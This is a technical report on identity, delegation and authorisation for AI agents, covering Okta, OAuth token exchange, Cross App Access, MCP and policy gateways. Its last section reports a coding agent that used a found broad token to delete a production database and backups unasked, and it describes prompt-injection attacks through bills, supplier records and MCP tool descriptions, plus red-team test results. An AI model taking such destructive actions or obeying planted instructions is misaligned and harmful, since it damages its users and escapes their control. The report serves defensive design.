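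Okta can also import agents from other platforms, and its *Apps that support AI agent imports* lists more than 20, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Okta can manage imported agents' connections to other resources for many of these platforms, but the list shows no such support for others, including Claude Managed Agents and Cursor Cloud Agents. An agent's presence in Okta's directory therefore does not mean that Okta controls what the agent can reach.

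Okta's announcements also emphasise its short-lived tokens more than its documentation does. In August, Okta (2026) described Agent SSO as issuing these tokens in place of stored credentials. This is true for applications that support Cross App Access. For other resources, Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes how an agent can use service accounts and fixed secrets from a vault. A vault is a much better place to store a secret than a configuration file, but the finance system would still receive a long-lived secret.

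### Ownership and withdrawal in Okta

In *Manage AI agents*, written while the product was in early access, every agent has a human owner, who certifies its intended use, approves its access requirements and oversees its compliance. The August announcement also promises "named human owners". Owners are optional in the newer registration instructions, though. Okta recommends at least two, so that an agent still has an owner if one leaves, and allows up to five individuals or a group. Customers with only Agent SSO cannot assign an owner. According to an Okta support article, they need either Okta for AI Agents or Okta Identity Governance.

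A newly registered agent is "staged" until an administrator activates it. An administrator can later deactivate it, and Okta's *AI agents* states that an inactive agent cannot authenticate or connect to resources. Only inactive agents can be deleted.

Okta requires an AI agent to have at least one active credential at all times, according to *Update AI agents*. If a client secret leaks and it is the agent's only active credential, the administrator must either activate a replacement before switching it off or deactivate the whole agent.

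Administrators cannot delete imported agents individually or edit their names in Okta. If an administrator deletes the application that connects Okta to the source platform, Okta deletes every agent imported through it, according to Okta's *Enable AI agent imports for an app*. If the administrator only turns off importing, the existing entries stay but Okta runs no further imports, so the entries could go out of date unnoticed.

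Okta also tries to find agents that nobody has registered. In the early-access version, a browser plug-in detected when employees approved new OAuth access. Okta now says it also detects agents through employees' devices and network traffic. The browser method would miss an agent that runs on a server with a static API key, because no employee approves anything in a browser.

### The Blueprint Alliance and other identity providers

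Okta launched the Blueprint Alliance, a group of technology vendors, at its annual conference in September 2026. The alliance, which is unrelated to Microsoft's blueprints, has published a reference architecture. This is a general plan of the components a company needs to control its agents and how those components fit together. Anthony (2026) reports in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* that Okta is working with Amazon's cloud division and the security company CrowdStrike to combine information about identities with controls on running agents.

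In *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security*, Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, lists four questions that the architecture should help security teams answer: where their agents are, what the agents can do, what they are doing and how the company should respond. Thiemann considers this a useful framework because buyers are confused about which products they need. He adds that the alliance does not prescribe particular technologies, because competing vendors would never have agreed on them. A company could therefore follow the architecture and still have products that do not work together. The four questions do not cover which model an agent uses, although the model could affect what the agent does.

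Okta has also made its agent products less dependent on its own directory. In spring 2026, it announced that customers could use Okta for their agents while keeping their employees' identities in another provider, such as Entra. On 10 November, it extended this option to agents' identities. クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026) reports that both employees' and agents' identities can now stay in another provider that supports Cross App Access, such as Ping, Descope or Oracle. This spares companies a migration, but an agent's owner, permissions and credentials may then be in different systems. An administrator who disables the agent in one system needs to know whether the others will act on the change.

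### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google Cloud

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. Its identity component can store the details an agent needs to get OAuth tokens from an outside provider. JumpCloud's *Integrate Agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how this works with JumpCloud as the provider. An administrator creates an entry for the agent in JumpCloud, saves its client ID and secret, and then adds an OAuth client for outbound access in AgentCore. The agent then has an identifier from Amazon and a separate identity in JumpCloud. AWS's *interface OAuth2CredentialProviderAttributes* documents how to import an existing credential provider in code, using a library that is still in alpha.

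Google Cloud identifies a deployed agent by a path containing a project, a location and a "reasoning engine", according to Okta's *External IDs for AI agent providers*. Amazon's older Bedrock agents have a similar identifier, with a region, an account number and an agent ID. For AgentCore agents, Okta uses the identifier of the agent's runtime. Neither Google's path nor the older Amazon identifier includes the model, so neither can show on its own which model an agent calls, though a service could record the model in another field.

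### Where the model would go

The table compares the platforms on the same questions. "Unconfirmed" marks points on which the identifiers from Amazon and Google settle nothing.

| Question | Entra Agent ID | Okta for AI Agents | Amazon AgentCore and Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What object stands for the agent? | An agent identity, created from a blueprint | An AI agent entry in Okta's directory | Amazon: an agent runtime. Google: a reasoning engine |
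| What credential does it hold? | None. The blueprint holds a secret, a key or a federated credential | One active method out of five | AgentCore can hold OAuth client details for outside services. Google: unconfirmed |
| Who answers for it? | The sponsor | Its owners, if the company has assigned any | An owner in Okta, if the company imports the agent there. Otherwise unconfirmed |
| What ends its life? | Disabling or deleting the agent identity, or disabling its blueprint | Deactivation, then deletion. Imported entries also go if an administrator deletes the source application | Unconfirmed |
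| Does any field record the model or its version? | No dedicated field in the schemas from February and March 2026. Free-form tags and custom attributes are available | No dedicated field in the manual registration form. Custom attributes are available | No component for it in Google's path. Other fields unconfirmed |
| Who fills that field? | Whoever manages the entry, if the company chooses to use a tag or attribute | An administrator, if the company defines an attribute | Unconfirmed |
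| Does anything verify it or use it to decide on access? | The schemas describe no check of such a label against the running model | The registration form describes no such check | Unconfirmed |

Two Microsoft Entra schemas from before general availability have no field for an agent's model. The February schema for agent identities lists name, blueprint, creation date and status, among other properties. The March schema for blueprints has fields for permissions, credentials and a description of up to 1,024 characters. Both schemas allow additional properties, so Microsoft could have added a model field since. Okta's *AI Agent Registrations*, the reference for a beta version of its programming interface, gives an agent's profile only a name and a description. The newer form adds the platform and external ID. Imported agents may bring further attributes from their source platform, which could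 include the model.

Adding a model field to an inventory is not difficult. SailPoint, which sells software for reviewing who has access to what, already has one for older agents built on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's development platform. SailPoint's *Azure AI Foundry Agents Attributes* describes the field as an identifier for the model that the agent uses, "for example, a GPT variant". The record also includes top_p, a setting that affects how varied the model's output is. Together, the two fields come fairly close to describing a model version, but if the identifier is an alias, it does not show which weights the agent is using.

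For newer Foundry agents, SailPoint's *Microsoft Foundry Agent* lists an identifier that stays the same across all versions of an agent. This spares administrators from setting up access again after every small change to a prompt. But permissions attached to the identifier would also carry over to a version with a different model, unless the company had a separate rule for that case.

How reliable a model field is depends on who fills it in. An administrator can copy the model name from the harness's configuration, but the copy is accurate only until somebody edits the configuration. The harness could report the name with each request, which would catch those edits but not a provider pointing the same alias at a different model version. A platform that hosts both the agent and the model could fill in the field most reliably. The invoice agent's model runs at a separate provider, so Entra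 would have to get the version from that provider.

The company could still tag the invoice agent's entry in Entra with the model's name, which would help an administrator find every agent that depends on a particular model. But using the tag as a condition for payments would be risky. If the administrator wrote the tag in October and the provider pointed the alias at a new model in November, the tag would still show the old model, and the finance system would continue to accept the agent's tokens.

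## How an agent receives authority from a user or another agent

The invoice agent uses its own permissions when it processes the mailbox by itself, but if a clerk asks it to pay a particular bill, it needs a token that lets it act for the clerk.

The usual way to get such a token is OAuth's authorisation code flow, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend for agents. The harness sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server, where the clerk signs in and approves the access. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The harness then authenticates to the server as itself and trades the code for an access token, so the server can identify the program that collected the token. Whether the finance system can also identify it depends on what the server writes in the token.

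### Two tokens for one payment

Either of the tokens below would let the agent file a payment for the clerk. The first names only the clerk:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "aud":   "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub":   "clerk@example.com",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp":   1796472000
}
```

The second also names the agent:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
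  "aud":   "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub":   "clerk@example.com",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp":   1796472000,
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent" }
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the audience (the service that may accept the token) and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The subject, "sub", is the person whose authority the token represents, and the actor, "act", is the party using that authority.

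*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. Impersonation with a token is less dangerous than giving the agent the clerk's password, because the server can limit the token to one service, a short period or a single use. But the finance system and its log still show only the clerk. With the delegation token, the company could let a clerk pay up to €10,000 in person but only €500 through an agent.

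Sources differ on where the agent's name belongs. Kasselman and colleagues put it in a different claim, "client_id", which identifies the program that requested the token. This works if the invoice agent is registered as its own client, but if a hosted platform has one registration for all its agents, "client_id" identifies only the platform. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. Aaron Parecki and Brian Campbell co-wrote both drafts, so the drafts probably differ because they were written with different cases in mind, not because of a dispute.

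Neither arrangement suits an agent that works for a whole team. The "sub" claim holds one subject, but several clerks with different payment limits might give the invoice agent instructions in the same chat channel. In 2025, South found no widely used protocol for such shared agents. The company can give the agent its own permissions, but then the token no longer shows who asked for the payment. Alternatively, it can get a separate token for each clerk and rely on the harness to use the right one.

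### Token exchange, step by step

Suppose the clerk works in a web application for accounts staff, which passes the clerk's request and a token to the invoice agent. The token's audience is the agent, so the finance system should reject it. The agent has to trade it for one that the finance system will accept, and Jones and colleagues define the request for doing so. In simplified form, the harness sends the authorisation server:

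```
grant_type          token-exchange
subject_token       <the clerk's token>
subject_token_type  access_token
actor_token         <the invoice agent's own credential>
actor_token_type    jwt
resource            https://finance.example.com
scope               payments.create
```

The server then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It authenticates the harness. The standard lets a server skip this step, but anyone who stole the clerk's token could then exchange it for others.
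2. It validates the clerk's token and the agent's credential. If either is invalid, it must refuse the request.
3. It decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can contain a "may_act" claim that names a permitted actor, and the server can compare that name with the agent's credential.
4. It decides whether its policy allows the requested scope at the finance system.
5. It issues a new token, usually with a stated lifetime. If the scope differs from what the harness requested, the server must report the scope it granted.

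If the harness leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Including it does not guarantee delegation, because the server may still issue a token without an "act" claim. A company that wants to see its agents in the finance system's log therefore has to configure the server to add the claim.

If a harness requests several scopes at several services at once, the standard treats this as a request for every scope at every service. For example, if the invoice agent requests "read" and "write" at both the mailbox and the finance system, the request includes write access to the mailbox, even if the agent only needs to read the bills there. The harness can avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

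The exchange does not link the old token to the new one. If the company cancels the clerk's original token a minute later, the agent's token remains valid unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

### Cross App Access

In the exchange above, the clerk, the agent and the finance system share one authorisation server. But many business applications belong to other vendors and have their own authorisation servers. With ordinary OAuth, the clerk would have to approve the agent's access to each application separately, and the employer's identity provider would have no record of these connections.

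Parecki and colleagues put the identity provider in the middle. Their Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which vendors market as Cross App Access, relies on the fact that the applications already trust the employer's identity provider for employees' sign-in. Suppose the invoice agent needs to read purchase orders in a purchasing application that another company runs:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent through the employer's identity provider. The agent receives an ID token, a signed statement of who has signed in.
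2. The harness sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests a grant for the purchasing application, with the scope "orders.read".
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this agent. It then consults the administrator's policy on whether the agent may act for the clerk at that application. It can grant all, some or none of the requested scopes.
4. The identity provider signs the grant, a short-lived JWT whose only audience is the purchasing application's authorisation server.
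5. The harness authenticates to that server and presents the grant. The server checks the audience, and checks that the grant names the same client that has just authenticated.
6. The server finds the clerk's account, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

The clerk sees no consent screen for the purchasing application because the administrator has already made the decision. This is convenient and gives the employer a central record of which agents can reach which applications, but it also gives the clerk no opportunity to refuse.

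In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts a day. The agent could therefore keep reading purchase orders for up to a day after an administrator withdraws its approval.

The draft recommends this method only for clients that can keep a secret, so a coding agent on a laptop should send its user through the normal consent screen. The draft also leaves the actor undefined. A harness may include an actor token in step 2, and the grant may contain an "act" claim, but the draft has no rules for checking the token or filling in the claim. Parecki and colleagues warn that any future rules must prevent a client from combining a valid user token with an unrelated actor token to overstate that actor's authority. Until such rules exist, the purchasing application can rely on the names of the clerk and the client, but not necessarily the agent's.

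The proposal is an IETF working-group draft, not a standard. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. A company could put an MCP server in front of its finance system, and the invoice agent's harness would connect to that server through an MCP client. South recalls that MCP's first version had no authentication. MCP now uses OAuth. In the Agentic AI Foundation's walk-through, the MCP client obtains tokens from an authorisation server, and the MCP server checks them.

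The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. For the invoice agent, a first connection would work like this:

1. The harness calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request, and its metadata tells the harness which authorisation server to use. The refusal should also list the scopes that the harness needs.
2. The harness gets a client ID. Model Context Protocol (2026) allows three ways to do this: an administrator registers the client in advance, the client publishes a description of itself at a web address, or the client registers itself automatically.
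3. The clerk signs in and approves the access. The harness's requests to the authorisation server must include a "resource" parameter that identifies the MCP server.
4. If the authorisation server's response names its issuer, the harness must check that name.
5. The harness sends the token with its requests, and the MCP server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for it.

The last check, which the Model Context Protocol lists among its security requirements, matters because an agent may use many MCP servers from different companies. Without the check, a malicious server could take the token the agent sends and use it at the finance system.

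Automatic registration is the weakest of the three ways to get a client ID. South points out that it creates large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's guide, reports that MCP has deprecated this method in favour of published descriptions. According to the guide, on 18 June MCP introduced an option for companies that uses the Cross App Access grant, so the identity provider can approve all of an employee's permitted MCP servers at sign-in.

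Some of the July changes affect long tasks. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to authorisation, all of which apply established OAuth practice. One clarifies how a client can request a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it uses to get new access tokens after the user has gone. Another deals with step-up authorisation, in which an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more permissions. The client should then request the new scopes together with those it requested before. The agent therefore keeps access it still needs, but its permissions can only grow as the task proceeds.

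The revision also removed sessions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that each request now includes the protocol version and client capabilities, which the two sides previously exchanged in an opening handshake. An MCP server therefore can't rely on having checked the agent at the start of a session.

MCP's rules cover the connection between the client and the MCP server. In 2025, South described the next connection, from the MCP server to the finance system, as a gap that developers mostly filled with custom code. The easiest custom code forwards the agent's token to the finance system. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern because each extra program that handles a token is another place it can be stolen from. They recommend that the MCP server use token exchange to get its own token for the finance system.

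### Approval when the user is absent

An agent may still be working hours after the clerk has closed the browser. A refresh token covers work that the clerk approved in advance, but it does not help if the agent finds an unusually large bill and the company wants the clerk to approve that payment.

Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, handles this case without a browser. The harness asks the authorisation server for approval and includes a short message, such as "Pay €4,200 to Northgate Paper". The server sends a notification to the clerk's phone, where the clerk approves or refuses the request. If the clerk approves, the harness receives a token.

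South describes three ways for the harness to get the result. In poll mode, the harness checks the server at intervals. In ping mode, the server notifies the harness that a decision is ready, and the harness collects the token. In push mode, the server sends the token directly. The agent can work on other bills in the meantime.

Many agent products ask the user to confirm a tool call in a chat window. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept this confirmation alone as authorisation, because it happens in software that the agent's own harness controls. The harness must turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorisation server before it accesses the finance system. They also acknowledge that CIBA fits agents poorly, because the client starts the CIBA process, whereas the need for approval may arise in the middle of a task.

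If the harness lets the model write the approval message on the clerk's phone, a model that has followed instructions hidden in a bill could describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The harness should fill in the payee and amount from the payment request instead. Even accurate messages are of little use if the clerk gets a hundred a day. South calls this consent fatigue and suggests asking people only about unusual or risky requests and using written policies for the rest.

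### Transaction tokens

The finance system may consist of several programs. One might receive the payment request, another might check the budget, and a third might instruct the bank. If they pass the agent's access token from one to the next, a thief who finds it in the budget program's log could use it to request a different payment.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token at the entrance to the finance system. This token carries:

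- a unique identifier for the transaction
- the identity information from the original token
- details of the caller, such as its network address
- details of the transaction, such as the amount

Programs inside the finance system accept the transaction token only for this payment. A thief can't use it as an access token, attach it to another payment or change €4,200 to €42,000. The token also expires quickly. If the bank's service needs an access token of its own, the finance system can obtain one by presenting the transaction token in another exchange.

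A transaction token preserves the agent's request as it arrived, so if the model chose the wrong supplier, every program in the chain will receive that same choice.

### A chain of three agents

Agents can also delegate to each other. Suppose that the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a bill. It passes the job of comparing the bill with the company's records to a matching agent, which in turn asks a lookup agent for the supplier's bank details. Each agent needs less access than the one before:

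| Holder | Scopes |
|---|---|
| Clerk | invoices.read, suppliers.read, suppliers.write, payments.create |
| Invoice agent | invoices.read, suppliers.read, payments.create |
| Matching agent | invoices.read, suppliers.read |
| Lookup agent | suppliers.read |

The order of events is important. Before the invoice agent hands over the job, it should ask the authorisation server for a token that contains only the matching agent's two scopes and has the matching agent as its audience. If it passed on a token with all three of its own scopes, the matching agent could exchange it for one that allows payments, and the server would have no reason to object. The matching agent has to narrow the permissions again before it calls the lookup agent. The lookup agent then exchanges what it receives for a token that the supplier database accepts:

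```
{
  "aud":   "https://suppliers.example.com",
  "sub":   "clerk@example.com",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/lookup-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/matching-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" is the current actor, and the most deeply nested one is the first agent in the chain.

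Now suppose that an attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's record. The lookup agent's model follows them, and its harness asks the server for permission to create payments. The server should compare the request with the token that the lookup agent presents:

```
held       = { suppliers.read }
requested  = { suppliers.read, payments.create }
requested − held = { payments.create }   → not empty, so refuse
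```

The server should issue a new token only if every scope the agent requests is already in the token it presents, and the new token should expire no later than the old one. A server that instead checked the request against the clerk's permissions would wrongly give the lookup agent the wider scope, because the clerk is still the subject of the token and is allowed to create payments.

Token exchange does not require this check. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope, but they leave that decision to the server's policy. They say only that the old token's expiry time may influence the new one's. A company has to find out whether its own authorisation server performs the check.

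### Why the check fails between services

The comparison works because one server defined all the scope names. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service that uses it. If another company runs the supplier database, its scopes might be "vendor.view" and "vendor.full". Its authorisation server would then receive a token that allows "suppliers.read" and a request for "vendor.view". Because the two sets of names don't overlap, the server would have to either refuse every request or guess whether the scopes match.

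Matching permission names can be worse than different ones, because nothing alerts the server when their meanings differ. "Read" might cover one folder in the first service and every bank account number in the second.

An administrator can write a table that translates one service's scopes into another's, but somebody has to maintain it for every pair of services. OAuth also has a format for structured permissions, which Parecki and colleagues support in their grant. The format could express "payments to this supplier, up to €500", and a server could check that a later request stays below €500. Both services would still have to interpret the fields the same way.

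Cross App Access does not make the comparison. The harness starts with an ID token, which identifies the clerk but contains no permissions for the purchasing application. The administrator's policy and the application's own rules therefore set the limit. This is reasonable for a single connection. In a longer chain, each new application needs a new grant, and the draft has no rule for comparing that grant with the previous one. If an administrator configured the two policies separately, a lookup agent could end up with more access at the last application than the invoice agent had at the first.

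Some token formats enforce narrowing without a central server. South discusses Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent add restrictions to a token and hand on the result without contacting the issuer. In a Macaroon, each restriction goes into a new signature that the agent computes from the previous one:

sigₙ = HMAC(sigₙ₋₁, restrictionₙ)

HMAC is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The next agent receives only the latest signature, so it can add restrictions but can't remove existing ones. The service that issued the original token holds the first key and can recompute the whole series of signatures. This prevents an agent from widening the authority it received, but the service must still understand each restriction. South regards the problem of cancelling such tokens after an agent has passed them on as largely unsolved.

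### Proposals for verifiable chains

The supplier database can read the list of agents in the nested "act" claims, but it can't verify each step because the authorisation server signs the token as a whole. The database has to trust that the server recorded the earlier steps correctly, including any that took place at other companies.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, argues that an attacker with two or more genuine tokens could combine their delegation steps into a chain that never happened. The server's signature prevents anyone from editing a finished token, so the attacker would presumably need a server that merges the steps without checking that they belong together.

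Jones and colleagues limit the damage by treating earlier actors as information only. The supplier database must base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level claims. If the company discovers that an attacker controls the matching agent, rejecting tokens that list that agent earlier in the chain would be a useful precaution, but the database is not supposed to reject a token for that reason alone. Instead, the company has to stop the authorisation server from issuing such tokens.

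Several proposals in 2026 address parts of this problem:

- Schwenkschuster (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, repeats the same exchange each time a request crosses from one organisation's systems to another's. Cross App Access is a specialised version of it. It is an IETF working-group draft, and its June version was due to expire on 4 December.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, or to classify what kind of thing an actor is. This is one person's draft from April, which no working group had adopted by then, and it was due to expire on 1 November.

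Neither had become a standard in those versions. A company that needs verifiable steps today would have to make each authorisation server sign its own step and get every service in the chain to check the signatures.

A chain may also fail to represent delegation among agents, because delegation can branch and merge, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. If the lookup agent answers one query for both the matching agent and a fraud-checking agent, a nested list can record only one of those paths. They found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

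### Who appears in the chain

All the names in these tokens belong to people, client programs or workloads:

| Token | Person | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation token | "sub" | None required |
| Delegation token | "sub" | "act", with earlier actors nested inside it |
| Cross App Access grant | "sub" | "client_id", and optionally "act" |
| Transaction token | Identity information from the original token | The caller's details |

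None of these formats requires the name of a model, but they allow it, since a JWT can contain extra claims. South argues that an agent's identity should include its model and version so that services can judge the risk, and suggests fields such as "agent_model" and "agent_version". The authorisation server would need a source for these values, and in a token exchange it receives only the clerk's token and the agent's credential.

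The lack of model information in the tokens matters more with delegation, because each agent in a chain may use a different model. The invoice agent might use an expensive model from one provider, while the lookup agent uses a cheap one from another. If the lookup agent returns the wrong bank details and the invoice agent pays them, the tokens can help the company find which agent made the mistake, but not which model that agent was using.

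## Limiting and withdrawing an agent's permissions while it runs

The finance system can verify every name and scope in the invoice agent's token and still make a payment that nobody at the company wanted. The token shows that the agent may file payments for the clerk, but not why it is filing this one.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives its standing instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's bill as one run of text. If the bill contains an instruction to pay a different account, the model may follow it. This kind of prompt injection is a new form of an old problem called the confused deputy, in which a program that holds authority from one party mistakenly uses it for another. Whoever planted the instruction can't log in to the finance system but can exploit the agent's access to it.

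Surapani and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the damage depends on what the agent could do when it read the planted text, not on how sophisticated the text was. An agent that can read bills but not pay them cannot send money to a thief, however persuasive the bill. Training a model to ignore such text makes attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying, so the researchers consider even a failure rate of a few per cent too high for irreversible actions.

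The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) cites demonstrations, published by researchers at Invariant Labs, of attacks on the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor. The attacks copied configuration files and SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. Such attacks rely on a malicious MCP server. The model reads the server's tool descriptions to decide how to use the tools, so an attacker can put instructions in the descriptions. The server might at first offer only a harmless random fact of the day and change its behaviour later. The attacker did not need to steal a password first.

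### A database deleted with a valid token

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody is attacking it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that it also deleted the backups stored with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

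Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but a deletion made through its API took effect immediately.

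The API handled the agent's request like one from a developer's command line or an automated deployment job, because the token did not distinguish between the three. A separate identity for the agent would have let Railway or PocketOS apply stricter rules to it, such as requiring a person's approval before it deleted anything in production. Without such rules, a separate identity would not have prevented the deletion.

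Railway recovered the database and says the customer has all its data back, but the OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, lists significant data loss. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. It also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent connected this way can still use a permitted tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

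### Checking each call outside the model

A company can check every tool call at the moment the agent makes it. A program called a gateway, or policy enforcement point, intercepts the call and asks a policy engine whether to allow it. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay €4,200 to Northgate Paper:

1. The model returns a tool call with the payee and the amount.
2. The harness sends the call to the gateway instead of directly to the finance system.
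3. The gateway verifies the agent's credential and the clerk's token.
4. The gateway asks the policy engine whether this agent may make this payment for this clerk.
5. The policy engine applies the company's rules and returns a decision.
6. The gateway forwards the call, refuses it or holds it until a person decides. It records the outcome in a log.

The model is not involved in steps 2 to 6, so text hidden in a bill can change what the agent requests but not the rules the policy engine applies.

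AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, standardises the question in step 4, so that a company can use one vendor's gateway with another's policy engine. The question has four parts:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent",
                "id": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "create_payment" },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "northgate-paper" },
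  "context":  { "on_behalf_of": "clerk@example.com",
                "amount": "4200.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

The policy engine returns true or false, and can add further information. AuthZEN has no third value for "ask a person", so the engine would have to return false with a reason that the gateway treats as a request for approval.

The engine also needs something to compare the amount with, because the scope "payments.create" contains no limit. OAuth's format for structured permissions, Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), can put one in the token:

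```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type":       "supplier_payment",
  "actions":    ["create"],
  "locations":  ["https://finance.example.com"],
  "supplier":   "northgate-paper",
  "max_amount": "5000.00",
  "currency":   "EUR"
}]
```

With this permission, the engine can allow a payment of €4,200 to Northgate Paper and refuse one of €42,000, or any payment to another supplier. RAR sets these limits when the server issues the token. The check on each call can also use newer information, such as how much the agent has already paid that day.

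The company has to choose where to put the check. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find the same trade-off in each. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent can get around it more easily. A check inside the finance system is hard to avoid, but it may have access only to the name on the credential. They recommend using several layers of checks.

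### The aiAuthZ experiment

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested how much protection a gateway adds to a model's own caution. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway ties the agent's tool calls to the person who signed the latest message. A timestamp and a single-use number prevent replay, as in WIMSE's proof tokens. A message gains no authority by claiming to come from the agent's owner.

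The eight attack scenarios came from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. The original cases included strangers giving the agents orders, people pretending to be the owner, and requests for private data. Kodathala gave each scenario to 15 models five times, at different randomness settings, and counted an attack as successful if the model made the dangerous call at least once.

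| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Ranged from all eight scenarios (Fable 5) to three of eight (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Content-safety classifier | Flagged four of the eight attacks |
| Gateway | Blocked every dangerous call from every model |

Another model, Qwen3 Max, completed only four scenarios and refused one of them. The models made a dangerous call in 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused only half. The classifier looks for harmful text and missed attacks that read like ordinary requests. "Show me the contents of this file" is harmful only if the person asking has no right to see it.

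The gateway's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because its policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test identified every caller as someone else. Kodathala acknowledges this and puts more weight on the outcome being the same for all 15 models.

A second test in the same study compared the full gateway with two weaker designs on nine attacks. The full gateway blocked all nine. Rules about the tools' inputs, used alone, blocked four and missed the five in which an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use. Delegation tokens alone blocked none, because they do not restrict a tool's inputs. Kodathala built simplified versions of the two weaker designs, so these results are not scores for the products that inspired them.

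A third test is closer to the invoice agent's situation. It used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, in which the agent works for a legitimate user but reads instructions planted by an attacker. The user's signature does not help, because the agent makes the attacker's payment under the user's identity. Limits on the tools' inputs, mainly a list of known payees, stopped all seven calls that served the attacker. They also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested. Neither model had carried out a successful attack even without the gateway, so on these tasks the drawback of the limits was clearer than the benefit. A company could reduce this drawback by sending first payments to a person for review instead of refusing them.

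The experiment is small, and the same person designed the gateway and ran the tests. It does not directly compare the gateway with defences that run inside the agent's process. Other researchers also cannot be sure of repeating it on the same models, because the providers may have changed them since.

Results from a similar system, the Open Agent Passport, provide some support. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, reports that a strict policy in that system reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. This result assumes that the attacker has not compromised the system that enforces the policy.

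A gateway can check only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent products and left their built-in file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. A company that uses a gateway therefore has to disable overlapping tools or block the agent's other network connections. A stronger measure is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. The PocketOS agent could not have used Railway's API directly if the token had been on a gateway instead of the user's machine.

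### What a check on one call can miss

A sequence of calls may be unacceptable even if each call is acceptable on its own. The invoice agent may need to read suppliers' bank details and send email, but it should not email those details to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent should need fresh authorisation for any change it makes after reading untrusted text. The invoice agent would need it for nearly every payment, since it reads bills from outside the company. Surapani and colleagues also found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine over a whole task.

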